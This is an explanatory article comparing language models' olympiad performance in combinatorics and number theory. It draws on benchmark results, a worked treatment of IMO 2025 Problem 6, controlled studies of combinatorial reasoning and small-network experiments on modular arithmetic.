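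The gap narrowed almost entirely because combinatorics scores rose. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the public Deep Think and the gold-medal system scored 48%, 49% and 69% in combinatorics, and 77%, 77% and 78% in number theory. The public Deep Think explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, which raised its geometry score by nine points but barely changed its combinatorics score. The later gain in combinatorics must have come from something else in the gold-medal system, such as further training or more computing time, but the scores can't show which.

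Accuracy on number theory oddly stayed at 77 or 78%. The problems still missed may be much harder than the rest, or some of the stored answers may be wrong. Wrong stored answers would lower every system's score by the same amount, but Grok 4 scored 80.9%, so at least a few more points were available.

Google DeepMind also used these benchmarks while developing the gold-medal system, so its scores may overstate how well it would do on new problems.

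### How well the bands match

People assign difficulty bands by judgement, and a band is wide enough that its combinatorics problems could be harder than its number theory problems. Even strong contestants judge difficulty badly. In Chen's experience, students confidently predict that three quarters of contestants will solve a problem and are then far off.

Chen's ratings label each IMO problem by subject, which allows a rough check. The table gives the average rating of the 150 problems from 2000 to 2024, with the number of problems in brackets.

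| Subject | Problems 1 and 4 | Problems 2 and 5 | Problems 3 and 6 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 8.6 (11) | 22.6 (17) | 36.8 (14) | 23.7 (42) |
| Geometry | 10.5 (21) | 20.0 (10) | 39.6 (12) | 20.8 (43) |
| Number theory | 7.5 (10) | 23.5 (10) | 36.7 (6) | 20.4 (26) |
| Combinatorics | 11.3 (8) | 27.7 (13) | 39.4 (18) | 29.7 (39) |

Combinatorics problems at the IMO are harder than number theory problems by about nine points. Much of this gap arises because 18 of the 39 combinatorics problems were at position 3 or 6, usually the hardest positions, compared with six of the 26 number theory problems. A benchmark that collected IMO problems without matching difficulty would make models look worse at combinatorics for this reason alone.

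Chen still rates combinatorics problems 3 to 4 points higher than number theory problems at the same position. If IMO-AnswerBench has the same bias, its bands don't match the two subjects perfectly on difficulty. Chen's average rating rises by 14 or 15 points from each pair of positions to the next, and the first imaginary model loses 20 percentage points of accuracy at each of those steps. A difference of 3 to 4 rating points would lower the model's accuracy by about 4 to 6 percentage points, roughly a fifth of the gap that most systems show. This estimate is rough because IMO-AnswerBench draws on many contests besides the IMO, and the hardest positions include only six number theory problems.

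Some evidence suggests that models do worse on problems in harder bands. When experts marked 1,000 proofs by Google's internal models, the share that were correct or almost correct fell steadily from easy to hard problems. But human ratings match models' error rates loosely on individual problems, with a rank correlation of only 0.34 in one analysis of 2,000 questions in *RIDE*.

The models failed to solve two problems in the lowest difficulty band of the proof benchmark that Luong and colleagues built alongside IMO-AnswerBench. One is a standard inequality, on which no model earned any marks. The other has 101 numbered stones in a circle. Stone 101 is blue, the other odd-numbered stones are white and the even-numbered ones are red. Each move repaints one stone, and neighbouring stones may never have the same colour. The task is to prove that no series of moves can swap the red and white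 stones and leave stone 101 as the only blue one.

With three colours, a stone can change colour only if its two neighbours match. If both neighbours are white, for example, turning the stone from red to blue creates one white-then-blue pair and one blue-then-white pair, reading round the circle. The number of blue-then-white pairs minus the number of white-then-blue pairs therefore never changes. It is 1 at the start and would have to be −1 at the end, so the swap is impossible. None of the models found such a quantity.

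### Altered problems

To stop models from relying on memory, Luong and colleagues altered the problems by rewording them, changing numbers or adding irrelevant details. They also tested five models on the originals. Each cell below gives the scores before and after the changes.

| Model | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 78.8 → 75.5 | 78.3 → 80.9 | 61.8 → 55.9 |
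| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 → 73.4 | 78.8 → 77.1 | 53.0 → 48.0 |
| o4-mini | 75.1 → 71.2 | 75.1 → 75.3 | 52.9 → 46.6 |
| o3 | 67.4 → 62.8 | 67.5 → 68.0 | 46.8 → 43.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.2 → 20.6 | 27.6 → 27.6 | 15.5 → 17.8 |

The changes lowered most models' accuracy by 4 to 6 points in combinatorics and by almost nothing in number theory. The gap between the two subjects was already 12 to 26 points on the original problems, so the changes explain only part of it. For all five models, accuracy on the original algebra problems was within a point of accuracy on the original number theory problems, so number theory's small lead over algebra comes from the changes. Number theory still has an advantage, because it ties with algebra despite having far more hard problems.

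The drop in combinatorics could mean that models had memorised more of those problems, or that the alterations made the problems harder. One example suggests the second explanation is at least possible. A 2005 problem from the US team selection test concerns 2n sets, each with m elements, drawn from the numbers 1 to mn. Any two sets share at most one element, every number belongs to exactly two sets, and the task is to find the largest m. The altered version fixes n at 25 and adds a set of random integers and a function, both irrelevant to the question.

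The solution needs an upper bound on m and a construction that reaches it. Each of the 25m numbers belongs to exactly two of the 50 sets, so it corresponds to a pair of sets. No two numbers correspond to the same pair, because two sets share at most one element. There are 50 × 49/2 = 1,225 pairs, so 25m is at most 1,225 and m is at most 49. Assigning a different number to every pair gives each set 49 numbers, which reaches the bound. The irrelevant function doesn't affect the argument, but a model could misread it.

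### Guessable answers

Some answers may be easier to guess in number theory than in combinatorics, which would widen the gap even if models reasoned equally well in both subjects. A model can often test a claim about small whole numbers with a little arithmetic, but listing every arrangement in a combinatorics problem quickly becomes impractical.

Luong and colleagues rewrote yes-or-no questions to make the answers harder to guess. They also asked for a single number where a problem had several answers, as OlymMATH does. For example, the answer to one original problem was "all powers of 2 and all odd numbers". The new version asks how many numbers from 2 to 2,000 qualify, and the answer is 1,009 (999 odd numbers plus 10 powers of 2).

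A model can still guess the full pattern from small cases. Grading proofs would catch this, but the published results on the team's 60 proof problems are not broken down by subject.

### Accuracy by subject and band

A table of accuracy by both subject and difficulty band would settle several of these questions, but Luong and colleagues published only the number of problems in each band and the accuracy in each subject. In EvalScope's *IMO-AnswerBench*, a guide to running the test with the EvalScope software, a sample record gives a problem's subject, topic and source contest but not its difficulty, so anyone who wanted to build the table would probably have to rate the 400 problems again.

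The published figures put some limits on GPT-5's accuracy within each difficulty band. Only 53 of the 100 number theory problems are below the hard band, and GPT-5 solved about 71, so it must have solved at least 18 of the 47 hard ones. It missed about 30 algebra problems, at most 11 of them hard, so at least 19 were medium or easier. The limits are much weaker for combinatorics, where GPT-5's 46% could mean that it solved none of the 46 hard problems and 86% of the others, or that it was moderately weak in every band.

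### Scores in 2026

Newer systems make fewer errors, which limits how large the gap between subjects can be. On LLM Stats' *IMO-AnswerBench* leaderboard, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max was second in June 2026 with 89.8% overall, or about 41 wrong answers in 400. A 25-point gap between number theory and combinatorics would require at least 25 of those errors to be in combinatorics. That is possible, but a smaller gap seems more likely.

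Scores on the 30 advanced proof problems have also risen. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that picks out the unproven claims that a stalled proof depends on, then tries to prove and disprove each one without showing the model the original proof. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it earned 87.6% of the marks, compared with 65.7% for the gold-medal system. It lost about 26 of the 210 marks, equivalent to fewer than four whole problems, which is too few to compare four subjects.

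### Other studies

Other studies report results by difficulty and by subject separately, so they don't compare subjects at the same difficulty. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) is a large collection of proofs written by models. On its MathArena problems, incorrect proofs became more common as difficulty rose, and geometry had the highest share of incorrect proofs among the four subjects. This doesn't show that models are weaker at geometry, because the geometry problems may have been harder.

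HARP labels each of its American contest problems by difficulty and subject, and a former contestant with a perfect AMC 10 score assigned the subjects. Yue and colleagues report accuracy by level and by subject but not by both together, and they warn that prealgebra scores may be highest only because the problems are easier. Number theory was far from the weakest subject. o1-mini solved 82.9% of the number theory problems, its highest score in any subject, compared with 75.4% in counting and probability and 67.1% in geometry. Seven of the ten models did better in number theory than in counting and probability, by at most 7.5 points. These gaps are much smaller than those on IMO-AnswerBench, and HARP's counting problems come from contests where standard formulas often suffice.

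## Controlled tests of combinatorial reasoning

In 2025, models did much worse in combinatorics than in number theory, even on problems that people rated about equally hard. One possible reason is that olympiad combinatorics often requires a solver to invent an object, such as a tiling or a colouring, that meets its conditions everywhere at once, and few standard methods apply. Some problems also seem to call for a mental picture, which a model trained mostly on text may be unable to form. Models may also misread the rules of an unfamiliar game or arrangement.

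An overall score can't separate these causes. Better evidence comes from experiments that change one feature of a problem at a time, or that check the object and the proof separately.

### Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO

The last problem of the 2025 IMO combines most of these difficulties. The gold-medal AI systems missed it, and only six of about 600 contestants solved it. Chen (2025), in *IMO 2025 Solution Notes*, gives the wording and the answer. The task is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a grid of 2025 by 2025 squares so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The tiles can be any size, but they must follow the grid lines and not overlap.

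The obvious arrangement puts the holes on the diagonal. On a 4 by 4 grid, the covered squares then form two staircases, one on each side of the diagonal. Each staircase takes three tiles, so the total is six. Moving the holes makes room for a pinwheel of four dominoes around a 2 by 2 square, which uses only five tiles. In this drawing, each letter is a tile and each dot is a hole:

```
A . B B
A E E .
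. E E C
D D . C
```

Placing the holes along the diagonal of an n by n grid requires 2n − 2 tiles, which is 4,048 when n is 2025. The correct answer is 2,112.

The better tiling extends the pinwheel. When n is a square number k², the middle of the grid holds (k − 1)² square tiles of side k, and 4(k − 1) narrower tiles fill the edges. A 9 by 9 grid has four large squares, shown here in capitals, and eight edge tiles:

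```
a a a b b b . c c
a a a . P P P c c
. Q Q Q P P P c c
d Q Q Q P P P . e
d Q Q Q . R R R e
d . S S S R R R e
f f S S S R R R .
f f S S S . g g g
f f . h h h g g g
```

For n = 2025, k is 45, so there are 44² = 1,936 large squares and 4 × 44 = 176 edge tiles, or 2,112 tiles in all. Chen points out that the floor of the Sunshine Coast airport, the airport closest to the contest, has this pattern.

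The tiling gives only the construction, and the lower bound needs a separate argument. On the 4 by 4 pinwheel, mark the four corners and the square in row 2, column 2. Any rectangle that contains two marked squares also contains a hole, so each tile covers at most one of them, and covering all five takes at least five tiles.

That settles only one arrangement of holes. A 4 by 4 grid has 24 arrangements, and a 2025 by 2025 grid has 2025!, a number with more than 5,800 digits. The general proof, for an n by n grid, uses a theorem of Erdős and Szekeres. Listing the column number of the hole in each row, from top to bottom, gives 2, 4, 1, 3 for the pinwheel. Let a and b be the lengths of the longest increasing and longest decreasing lists that can be left after deleting numbers from this list. By the theorem, ab is at least n, so a + b is at least 2√n. It is then possible to mark n + a + b −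 3 squares, no two of which fit in one tile, so every arrangement needs at least n + 2√n − 3 tiles, which is 2,112 for n = 2025.

For the pinwheel, a and b are both 2, so the formula gives 5. For diagonal holes, a is n and b is 1, so it gives 2n − 2. A solver could correctly prove that diagonal holes need 4,048 tiles and still get the problem wrong, because other arrangements need fewer. The proof would not reveal this mistake. The construction comes from exploring different arrangements, while the bound depends on a property they all share, so a solver who succeeds at one may fail at the other.

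### Guiding models to the solution

*Vibe Reasoning* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how people guided two models to the answer and then to a proof. The models could run Python and keep notes in files. When asked directly, GPT-5 confidently answered 4,048. When asked to check small grids first, it computed the exact minimum for n = 2 to 8, found that 2n − 2 fails at n = 4, and proposed a new formula, (3n − 1)/2 rounded down.

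| n | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True minimum | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| 2n − 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| (3n − 1)/2, rounded down | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 13 |

The new formula agrees with every value GPT-5 had computed but first fails at n = 9, the next grid size. For n = 2025 it gives 3,037. Checking every arrangement becomes impractical by about n = 16, so a solver can't collect many more values this way.

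A person then pointed out that 2025 is 45² and told GPT-5 to focus on n = 4, 9, 16 and 25. The model found tilings with 5, 12, 21 and 32 tiles, identified their block structure and arrived at the formula n + 2√n − 3.

GPT-5 couldn't prove the bound, so the team gave that part to Gemini 3 Pro. When asked which mathematical tools might help, Gemini proposed marking squares that can't share a tile and connected the problem to the Erdős–Szekeres theorem. It tested its rule for choosing the squares on 100 random arrangements with n = 10, found that the rule worked on 98, and concluded that the bound was established. A bound has to hold for every arrangement, so unless the test was faulty, a rule that fails on 2% of those tested does not yet prove it. Wu and colleagues accept the proof, partly because its geometry matches the solution in Chen's notes.

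They conclude that models already have the knowledge these problems need but don't recognize when to apply it. GPT-5 recovered after being asked to check small cases, which fits that view. The hint about square numbers is harder to call general guidance because it points to the structure of this particular problem. The answer had been public since July 2025, so whoever wrote the hint could have known which structure to point to. Success also came after several failed sessions, and the transcripts total more than 24,000 lines. The team reports no run with the same tools and no human guidance, so the effect of the hints can't be separated from that of running code or switching models.

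The case suggests that a model can find such a tiling without imagining it, because GPT-5 found the structure by searching small grids with a program and looking for a pattern in the results.

### Building objects and proving bounds

*ComBench* tests the two tasks on a larger scale. Half of its 100 olympiad problems require only a written proof. The other half also require a specific object, such as a colouring or a graph, in a fixed format, which a program written for that problem checks. A model marks every proof out of seven, following a marking scheme for that problem. A failed check on the object lowers a high proof mark but doesn't change a low one.

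Ten models made four attempts at each problem. The table gives average scores for five of the models, in percent. The last column is the share of attempts with an object that passed the check.

| Model | Proof-only problems | Problems with an object | Objects that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.4 | 68.4 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.1 | 64.5 | 75.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43.5 | 63.4 | 75.0 |
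| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.8 | 52.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 17.9 | 22.7 | 40.5 |

Nine of the ten models did better on the half of the problems that ask for an object, which suggests that inventing objects isn't their main obstacle. This evidence isn't decisive, because nobody matched the two halves for difficulty, and the instructions for producing the object may help by making the goal more concrete. The four strongest models had their lowest scores in the category of problems about whether an object exists and how to construct it, and their highest in counting and graph theory. The two findings are compatible, because problems that ask for an object can come from other categories too, and some objects are much harder to find than others.

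Constructing mathematical objects and proving results seem to be partly separate skills. Kimi K2.6 was 19 points behind GPT-5.5 on the proof-only problems but only five points behind on those that required constructing an object. Counting each model's best of four attempts, Kimi led on the construction problems by 83.7% to 77.7%. That lead amounts to only three problems out of 50, so the large gap on proofs is the more reliable finding.

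A model can also write a good proof but give a faulty object. On problems that require an object, GPT-5.5's proofs earned 72.3% of the marks before the penalty for failed checks and 68.4% after it. In some of these solutions, the model asserted that an object exists but never fully specified it. A failed check may occasionally be unfair, because the program rejects valid objects in the wrong format.

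*ComBench* also classifies the main fault in each proof that fell short of full marks. In 41.2% the central idea was missing, and in 20.0% the model had proved or optimised the wrong thing, as in a proof that diagonal holes need 4,048 tiles. False lemmas, faulty inductions, unjustified leaps and missing cases accounted for another 25.5%. Most of the rest had the wrong format or received no mark. Weaker models produced most of the failures, so the breakdown may not describe the strongest models. Because it covers only combinatorics, it also doesn't show whether missing ideas are more common there than in number theory.

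The gap between finding answers and proving them is widest when a computer has to check the proofs. In *Discover and Prove*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a system in which gpt-oss-120b finds the answer and a specialised model, Goedel-Prover-V2, writes a proof in Lean. On 45 combinatorics problems with a definite answer, the system found 32 answers and proved one of them. On 340 Putnam problems, it found 293 answers and proved 19, so the gap isn't limited to combinatorics.

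Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 10 of the 100 problems in the full combinatorics set when the problem statements included the answers. The combined system, which had to find the answers itself, proved nine, so finding the answer was not the main obstacle, at least for these provers.

### Conditions that pile up

Another explanation is that combinatorics problems impose many conditions on one object, and models lose track of them. *CombEval* (Zhou, Kuželka and colleagues, 2026) tested this with counting problems that one program generates from a formal description and another solves exactly. The problems are new, so models can't have memorised them. Generating the problems also lets the researchers change one feature at a time.

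One of their examples has seven books, two on mathematics, one on physics and four on other subjects. The task is to choose five, including the mathematics and physics books, and arrange them in a row with the mathematics books side by side and both to the left of the physics book. There are 6 ways to choose the other two books. Treating the mathematics books as one block leaves four items, which have 24 orders, and the block comes before the physics book in half of them. The books inside the block can be in two orders, so the answer is 6 × 12 × 2 = 144. GPT-5.5 repeatedly left out the orders inside a block, which would give 72 here.

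In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues generated 2,000 problems with a single operation, such as choosing items or arranging them. They varied the number of items from 6 to 14 and the number of conditions from none to three. Most of the 11 models became less accurate as either number rose. Models did worst at arranging items in a sequence under rules about their relative order, and comparatively well at choosing items.

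A second experiment used problems with no conditions, each with ten items and a chain of one to four operations, such as choosing some items, choosing again from those, and then arranging the result. Accuracy fell substantially as the chain grew, even for the strongest models, although the program that calculates the exact answers took slightly less time on the longer chains. Longer chains gave models more intermediate results to keep track of, and some models may also have hit the limit of 4,096 output tokens.

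These are the best-controlled results on how the structure of a combinatorics problem affects accuracy, because the wording, the type of task and the source stay the same. They don't explain why models are better at number theory than at combinatorics, since longer solutions bring more errors in any subject and Zhou and colleagues did not run a parallel test in another subject. Their problems also require counting by known principles, not finding an unusual object.

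*Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested models on finding an object that meets a set of conditions. Three models wrote programs for 100 combinatorial problems, including scheduling, packing and puzzles, and the team ran the programs on 4,577 specific cases. In one version, the model had to design the whole search itself. In another, it only had to state the conditions in Python, and OR-Tools, a standard solver, did the searching.

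| Model | Own search, % correct | Conditions plus solver, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6 | 71.6 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 63.4 | 70.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 29.1 | 43.9 |

All three models did better when they left the search to the solver. When DeepSeek was also asked for faster programs, its score with the solver fell from 43.9% to 36.5%. In some such cases, a model had added an unverified limit, which can exclude the correct solution.

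The results fit the idea that models can state conditions better than they can satisfy them all at once. This support is indirect, because a mature solver would also outperform the search code most human programmers write. Scores also depended on the language in which the models stated the conditions. With MiniZinc, a specialised language that used the same solver, GPT-5.3 Codex fell to 52.2% and Gemini to 54.4%, below their scores with their own search code.

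### Misread problems

Nikolaiev and colleagues tested the effect of wording by giving four models and 35 Ukrainian students aged 13 to 18 the same 25 problems in five versions. Each student saw only one version of each problem, and the comparison used the best five students in each group of seven. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Version | GPT-4 | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wording | 82 | 78 |
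| Formal textbook wording | 94 | 63 |
| Irrelevant detail added | 77 | 64 |
| Different, usually larger numbers | 67 | 70 |
| Retold as a story | 70 | 74 |

GPT-4's scores differed by a statistically significant amount between versions, but the students' scores did not. All of GPT-4's significant differences involved the textbook version, on which it did best. Its drops from the ordinary wording to the three harder versions were not significant, and the students' scores also varied by up to 15 points. The study therefore shows that GPT-4 was unusually good with textbook language, but gives weaker evidence that irrelevant details or a story confused it.

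Only some of the versions test the effect of wording alone. For example, one problem asks how many ways there are to divide 9 pearls among 3 girls, and the answer is 55. The version with larger numbers has 54 pearls and 13 girls, and the answer is about 4.9 trillion, so mistakes there can come from arithmetic.

The stories show misreading more clearly. In one, a knight takes one of three roads to a town, chooses one of seven horses there and takes one of five roads onward. The question is how many ways there are to travel, and the intended answer is 3 × 5 = 15. GPT-4 also multiplied by the number of horses and answered 105. It failed in all five attempts, while all five students answered correctly.

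Wording also misled the students. The textbook version of the pearl problem asks how many distinct sets of balls can result from nine draws with replacement from an urn of three balls. All five students got it wrong because they counted the draws in order, which gives 3⁹, or 19,683. GPT-4 gave the correct answer, 55, every time.

Newer models are much less sensitive to wording. Zhou and colleagues had a model rewrite 300 of their generated problems from the original stiff phrasing into short stories. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 80% of the problems in each form, but it solved about 15% of them in only one form. For GPT-5.5 that share was about 3.5%. The researchers kept a story only if a model could translate it back into the formal description and reach the same answer. This check ensures that both versions have the same solution, but it probably also removes the stories that models are most likely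 to misread.

GPT-5.5 still misread some conditions. For example, the test used "not together" to mean that the members of a group don't all form a single block in a sequence, but GPT-5.5 took it to mean that no two of them are neighbours. For three particular books in a row of five, the intended meaning allows 84 orders and the other only 12. Many people would probably misread the phrase too, so some of these errors come from the wording of the test.

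A model can repeat a misreading when it checks its own work. Liu and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b's errors with and without up to 30 rounds of checking and correction on 70 IMO shortlist problems, mostly in algebra and number theory, and on the 45 combinatorics problems. Each cell shows the number of errors without checking, then with it.

| Main error | Algebra and number theory | Combinatorics |
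|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the problem | 0 → 0 | 3 → 3 |
| Ignored or misused a condition | 3 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| Unsound reasoning | 2 → 2 | 5 → 3 |
| Arithmetic slip | 9 → 4 | 0 → 0 |
| Problem too hard for the model | 4 → 2 | 2 → 2 |

Checking removed five of the nine arithmetic slips but none of the three misunderstandings. In one of the three, on a 2010 IMO problem about moving coins between boxes, the model invented a move that the rules don't allow. The counts are small and leave out some failures of other types. Overall accuracy rose by seven points in both sets, from 54% to 61% in algebra and number theory and from 64% to 71% in combinatorics. The gain in combinatorics came mainly from correcting unsound reasoning.

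Misreading causes some errors, but three problems out of 45 are too few to explain a 25-point gap between combinatorics and number theory. The proportion may also be smaller in stronger models, which handle changes of wording better.

### Explanations without a direct test

The claim that olympiad combinatorics lacks standard methods rests mainly on argument. Khatibi, Radamovich and Brenner (2025) argue in detail in *EEFSUVA* that olympiad combinatorics is deliberately non-algorithmic. They say the problems often have no equation to manipulate or figure to analyse, so the solver has to create a structure on the spot. They argue that models learn to recognise and complete patterns, so a problem with a new structure gives them nothing to retrieve. They also mention the errors that build up over a long chain of steps.

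Khatibi and colleagues illustrate this with a game about removing coins from numbered boxes. In its reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a formula that it took to be the official answer to an IMO shortlist problem, though the formula disagreed with the model's own analysis of small cases. According to the researchers, the shortlist problem was similar to the game but not the same.

The benchmark has 39 problems with numerical answers, mostly from less familiar contests in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. GPT-5 solved 25% of the combinatorics problems, 43% of the number theory problems and all of the algebra problems. The number theory score may be based on as few as seven problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved none of the 39, which suggests that the problems were chosen partly because Gemini had failed them. If so, the scores don't measure how well models do on these contests in general.

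The argument would also apply to olympiad number theory, which Khatibi and colleagues describe in nearly the same terms, as a search for an unexpected trick that routine methods won't supply. If it were right, models would score similarly in combinatorics and number theory, but their scores differ at matched difficulty.

A direct test would give a model the missing object and measure how much its score improves. For Problem 6, that would mean supplying the 2,112-tile pattern and asking only for the bound, or supplying the bound and asking for the pattern. Running the same test on number theory problems, with the key idea supplied, would show whether models have more trouble inventing what they need in combinatorics than in number theory. None of these studies ran such a test. The provers that received the answers in advance come closest, but an answer such as 2,112 is far less informative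 than the tiling.

The spatial explanation has even less evidence behind it. Wu and colleagues argue that Problem 6 has a visual structure and that language models lack the intuition to see it, and others have suggested something similar about Problem 1 from the same contest. The obvious test is to present the same combinatorics problems with and without diagrams, or in equivalent forms with and without a grid. Problem 6 can be stated without a grid, because an arrangement of holes is a list of column numbers.

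In *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis*, Fu, Heddaya and Tan (2026) collected the MATH problems that Llama 3.3 70B failed five times out of five and had another model propose hypotheses about what the failures had in common. Llama then wrote new problems to fit the leading hypotheses. The researchers removed the flawed problems and tested Llama on 20 for each hypothesis.

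Llama solved 45% of the new problems on modular arithmetic, divisibility and properties of whole numbers, and 60% of those on spatial reasoning and geometric theorems, compared with 77% on MATH. The spatial reasoning result concerns geometry, so it is weak evidence about tilings. None of the ten hypotheses the researchers tested was about counting or combinatorics, and the largest weakness they found was in number theory.

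With 20 problems, a score of 45% has a margin of error of about 22 points. Two hypotheses that both centred on evaluating functions led to scores of 55% and 90%. Fu and colleagues also caution that a label such as "modular arithmetic" may not identify the cause of a failure. The cause could be the phrasing, the length of the solution or another skill the problem requires.

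## Training experiments on modular arithmetic and scarce subjects

Models described as weak at modular arithmetic may miscalculate remainders or fail number theory problems. These tasks take different skills. For example, dividing by 4 proves that 1,000,003 is not the sum of two square numbers. A square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1, so the sum of two squares leaves 0, 1 or 2, but 1,000,003 leaves 3. The calculation is easy, and the hard part is choosing to divide by 4, because dividing by 3, 5 or 7 rules nothing out.

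Researchers have studied the calculating skill by training small networks on remainder problems alone, which lets them control every example. There is less evidence about the problem-solving skill. The main proposal is that models do badly in some subjects, especially combinatorics, because their training data contains little material on them.

### Why remainders are hard for a transformer

Language models are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Any calculation a token depends on has to fit into a single pass, unless the model has already written down part of the result.

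The remainder when a long number is divided by 7 depends on all its digits. Dividing 123,456,789 by 7 leaves 1. Changing the 3 to a 4 adds a million, which leaves 1 when divided by 7, so the remainder becomes 2. Changing the 2 to a 3 adds ten million, which leaves 3, so the remainder becomes 4. Changing one digit keeps the remainder the same only if the digit changes by 7, such as from 2 to 9. Estimating a number's size is much easier, because the first few digits are enough.

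This may be why models sometimes get the beginning of a result right and the end wrong. The last digit of a result is its remainder after division by 10. According to the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), models are worse at finding this digit than the first, although people find it easier.

In modular arithmetic, a near miss earns no credit, so if the correct remainder is 2, then 3 is as wrong as 6. The way a model writes numbers can make this worse. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) showed this in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* by training small transformers on three-digit addition. Some networks read and wrote one digit per token, and others used a single token for each whole number. With whole-number tokens, training treats 577 as completely wrong when the answer is 578, although two of its three digits are right. The best digit-by-digit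 networks scored 100%, and the best whole-number networks scored 85.3%.

Baeumel and colleagues argue that the output format matters and the input format doesn't. Their training curves fit this, but the best networks with mixed formats scored 98.9% and 98.6%, so the final scores don't clearly distinguish between the two explanations. In models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3, any remainder below 1,000 is a single token, so the model has to compute the whole remainder in one pass.

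The way a model splits long numbers into tokens can also affect its accuracy. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split them into groups of three digits from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, inserted commas to force the usual grouping from the right, as in 8,302,080. On 90 addition problems, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Without commas, GPT-3.5 solved only 8.25% of the problems whose answer had more digits than either number being added. Almost all its wrong answers had the wrong fourth digit, where the second token starts.

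Digit grouping also matters for remainders. Because 1,001 is a multiple of 7, alternately adding and subtracting groups of three digits, starting from the right, preserves the remainder on division by 7. For 123,456,789, this gives 789 − 456 + 123 = 456, which leaves a remainder of 1. The rule fails if the groups start from the left and the number of digits isn't a multiple of three. A network that used the rule with groups formed from the left would have to adjust it for the number's length.

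Another approach, described in *IntSeqBERT* (2026), is to give a model of whole-number sequences each number's remainders for 100 divisors directly. This improved its predictions for larger numbers. But recovering an exact number requires several correct remainders at once, and the model predicted only about half of the remainders correctly. For numbers of 10²⁰ or more, it almost never recovered the right number.

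### What small networks learn

Transformers can learn exact modular arithmetic when the numbers are small. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a two-layer network on division mod 97. Here x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y, so 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. The network saw half of all possible equations, with each number shown as an abstract symbol, so digits and their grouping had no effect.

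The network had almost memorised its training equations within 1,000 steps, but it did little better than guessing on the others until about 100,000 steps. After nearly a million steps, it solved almost all of them. Power and colleagues named this delayed jump "grokking". Grokking doesn't always happen. A network trained on 95% of the equations for x³ + xy² + y still couldn't work out the rest.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer network adds mod 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it solved nearly all the others after about 10,000 passes through the training data. The network represents the numbers as positions on a clock with 113 hours. To add a and b, it turns the hand by the angle for a and then by the angle for b, so a total above 113 carries the hand past the top.

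The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the hand. On a single clock, the correct answer scores 1 and the next number scores 0.998, which is almost the same. The network widens this gap by using five clocks that arrange the numbers in different orders. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the next number about −2. Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing the five clocks from the network, which reduced its accuracy to chance.

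They also found that the network progresses gradually before the sudden jump. It first memorises the training pairs, then slowly builds the clocks while the memorised answers are still there. Accuracy on new pairs jumps when a training penalty on large parameters removes the memorised answers.

Multiplication reduces to the same method, according to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026). The trained networks convert numbers to positions in a cycle of powers and then add the positions on a clock. For example, the successive powers of 3 leave remainders of 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1 when divided by 7, and then the cycle repeats. Since 6 is third in the cycle and 4 is fourth, multiplying them means adding 3 and 4 to get position 7. In a cycle of six, that is the same as position 1, so the answer is 3, which is the remainder when 24 is divided by 7.

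These networks learn tables of roughly ten thousand entries. Longer numbers need a method that works on digits, and learning one can go wrong. In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained four-layer transformers to find the greatest common divisor (the largest number that divides both) of two numbers up to a million. In ordinary decimal notation, the network was right for 84.7% of random pairs, but always answering 1 would score about 61%, because that share of random pairs has no larger common divisor.

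The network's mistakes were predictable because it recognised only divisors with no prime factors other than 2 and 5, which can be identified from a decimal number's last digits. It answered with the largest of these that divided both numbers, so it answered 5 when the true answer was 15, and 1 when the true answer was 7. It was right for only 13 of the answers from 1 to 100. Writing the numbers in base 420, which has many small factors, raised this to 38, and base 11 lowered it to 2. Network size made almost no difference. In base 30, a network with fewer than 300,000 parameters scored 93.3% on random pairs, and a network with 714 million scored 93.4%.

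The choice of training examples mattered much more. Nearly all random numbers up to a million have five or six digits, so Charton's training set contained almost no pairs such as 6 and 9. When he made numbers of every length equally common, his network got 48 of the 100 possible answers right. The table compares this with two later experiments that also changed the training examples.

| Study | Task | Uniformly random examples | Changed examples |
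|---|---|---|---|
| Charton | Greatest common divisor, answers 1 to 100 | 13 right | 48 right |
| Africa | Remainder of aᵇ divided by c | 13% | 80% |
| Saxena | Sum of 16 numbers mod 257 | 1.3% | 99.8% |

The second row comes from *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (Africa, Kapoor and Sorg, 2025). Here a and b run up to a million and c up to 100. The improvement again came from including more small numbers. The network learned related divisors together. Its accuracy for the multiples of 23 (23, 46, 69 and 92) rose from 20% to 100% within the same 25 rounds of training.

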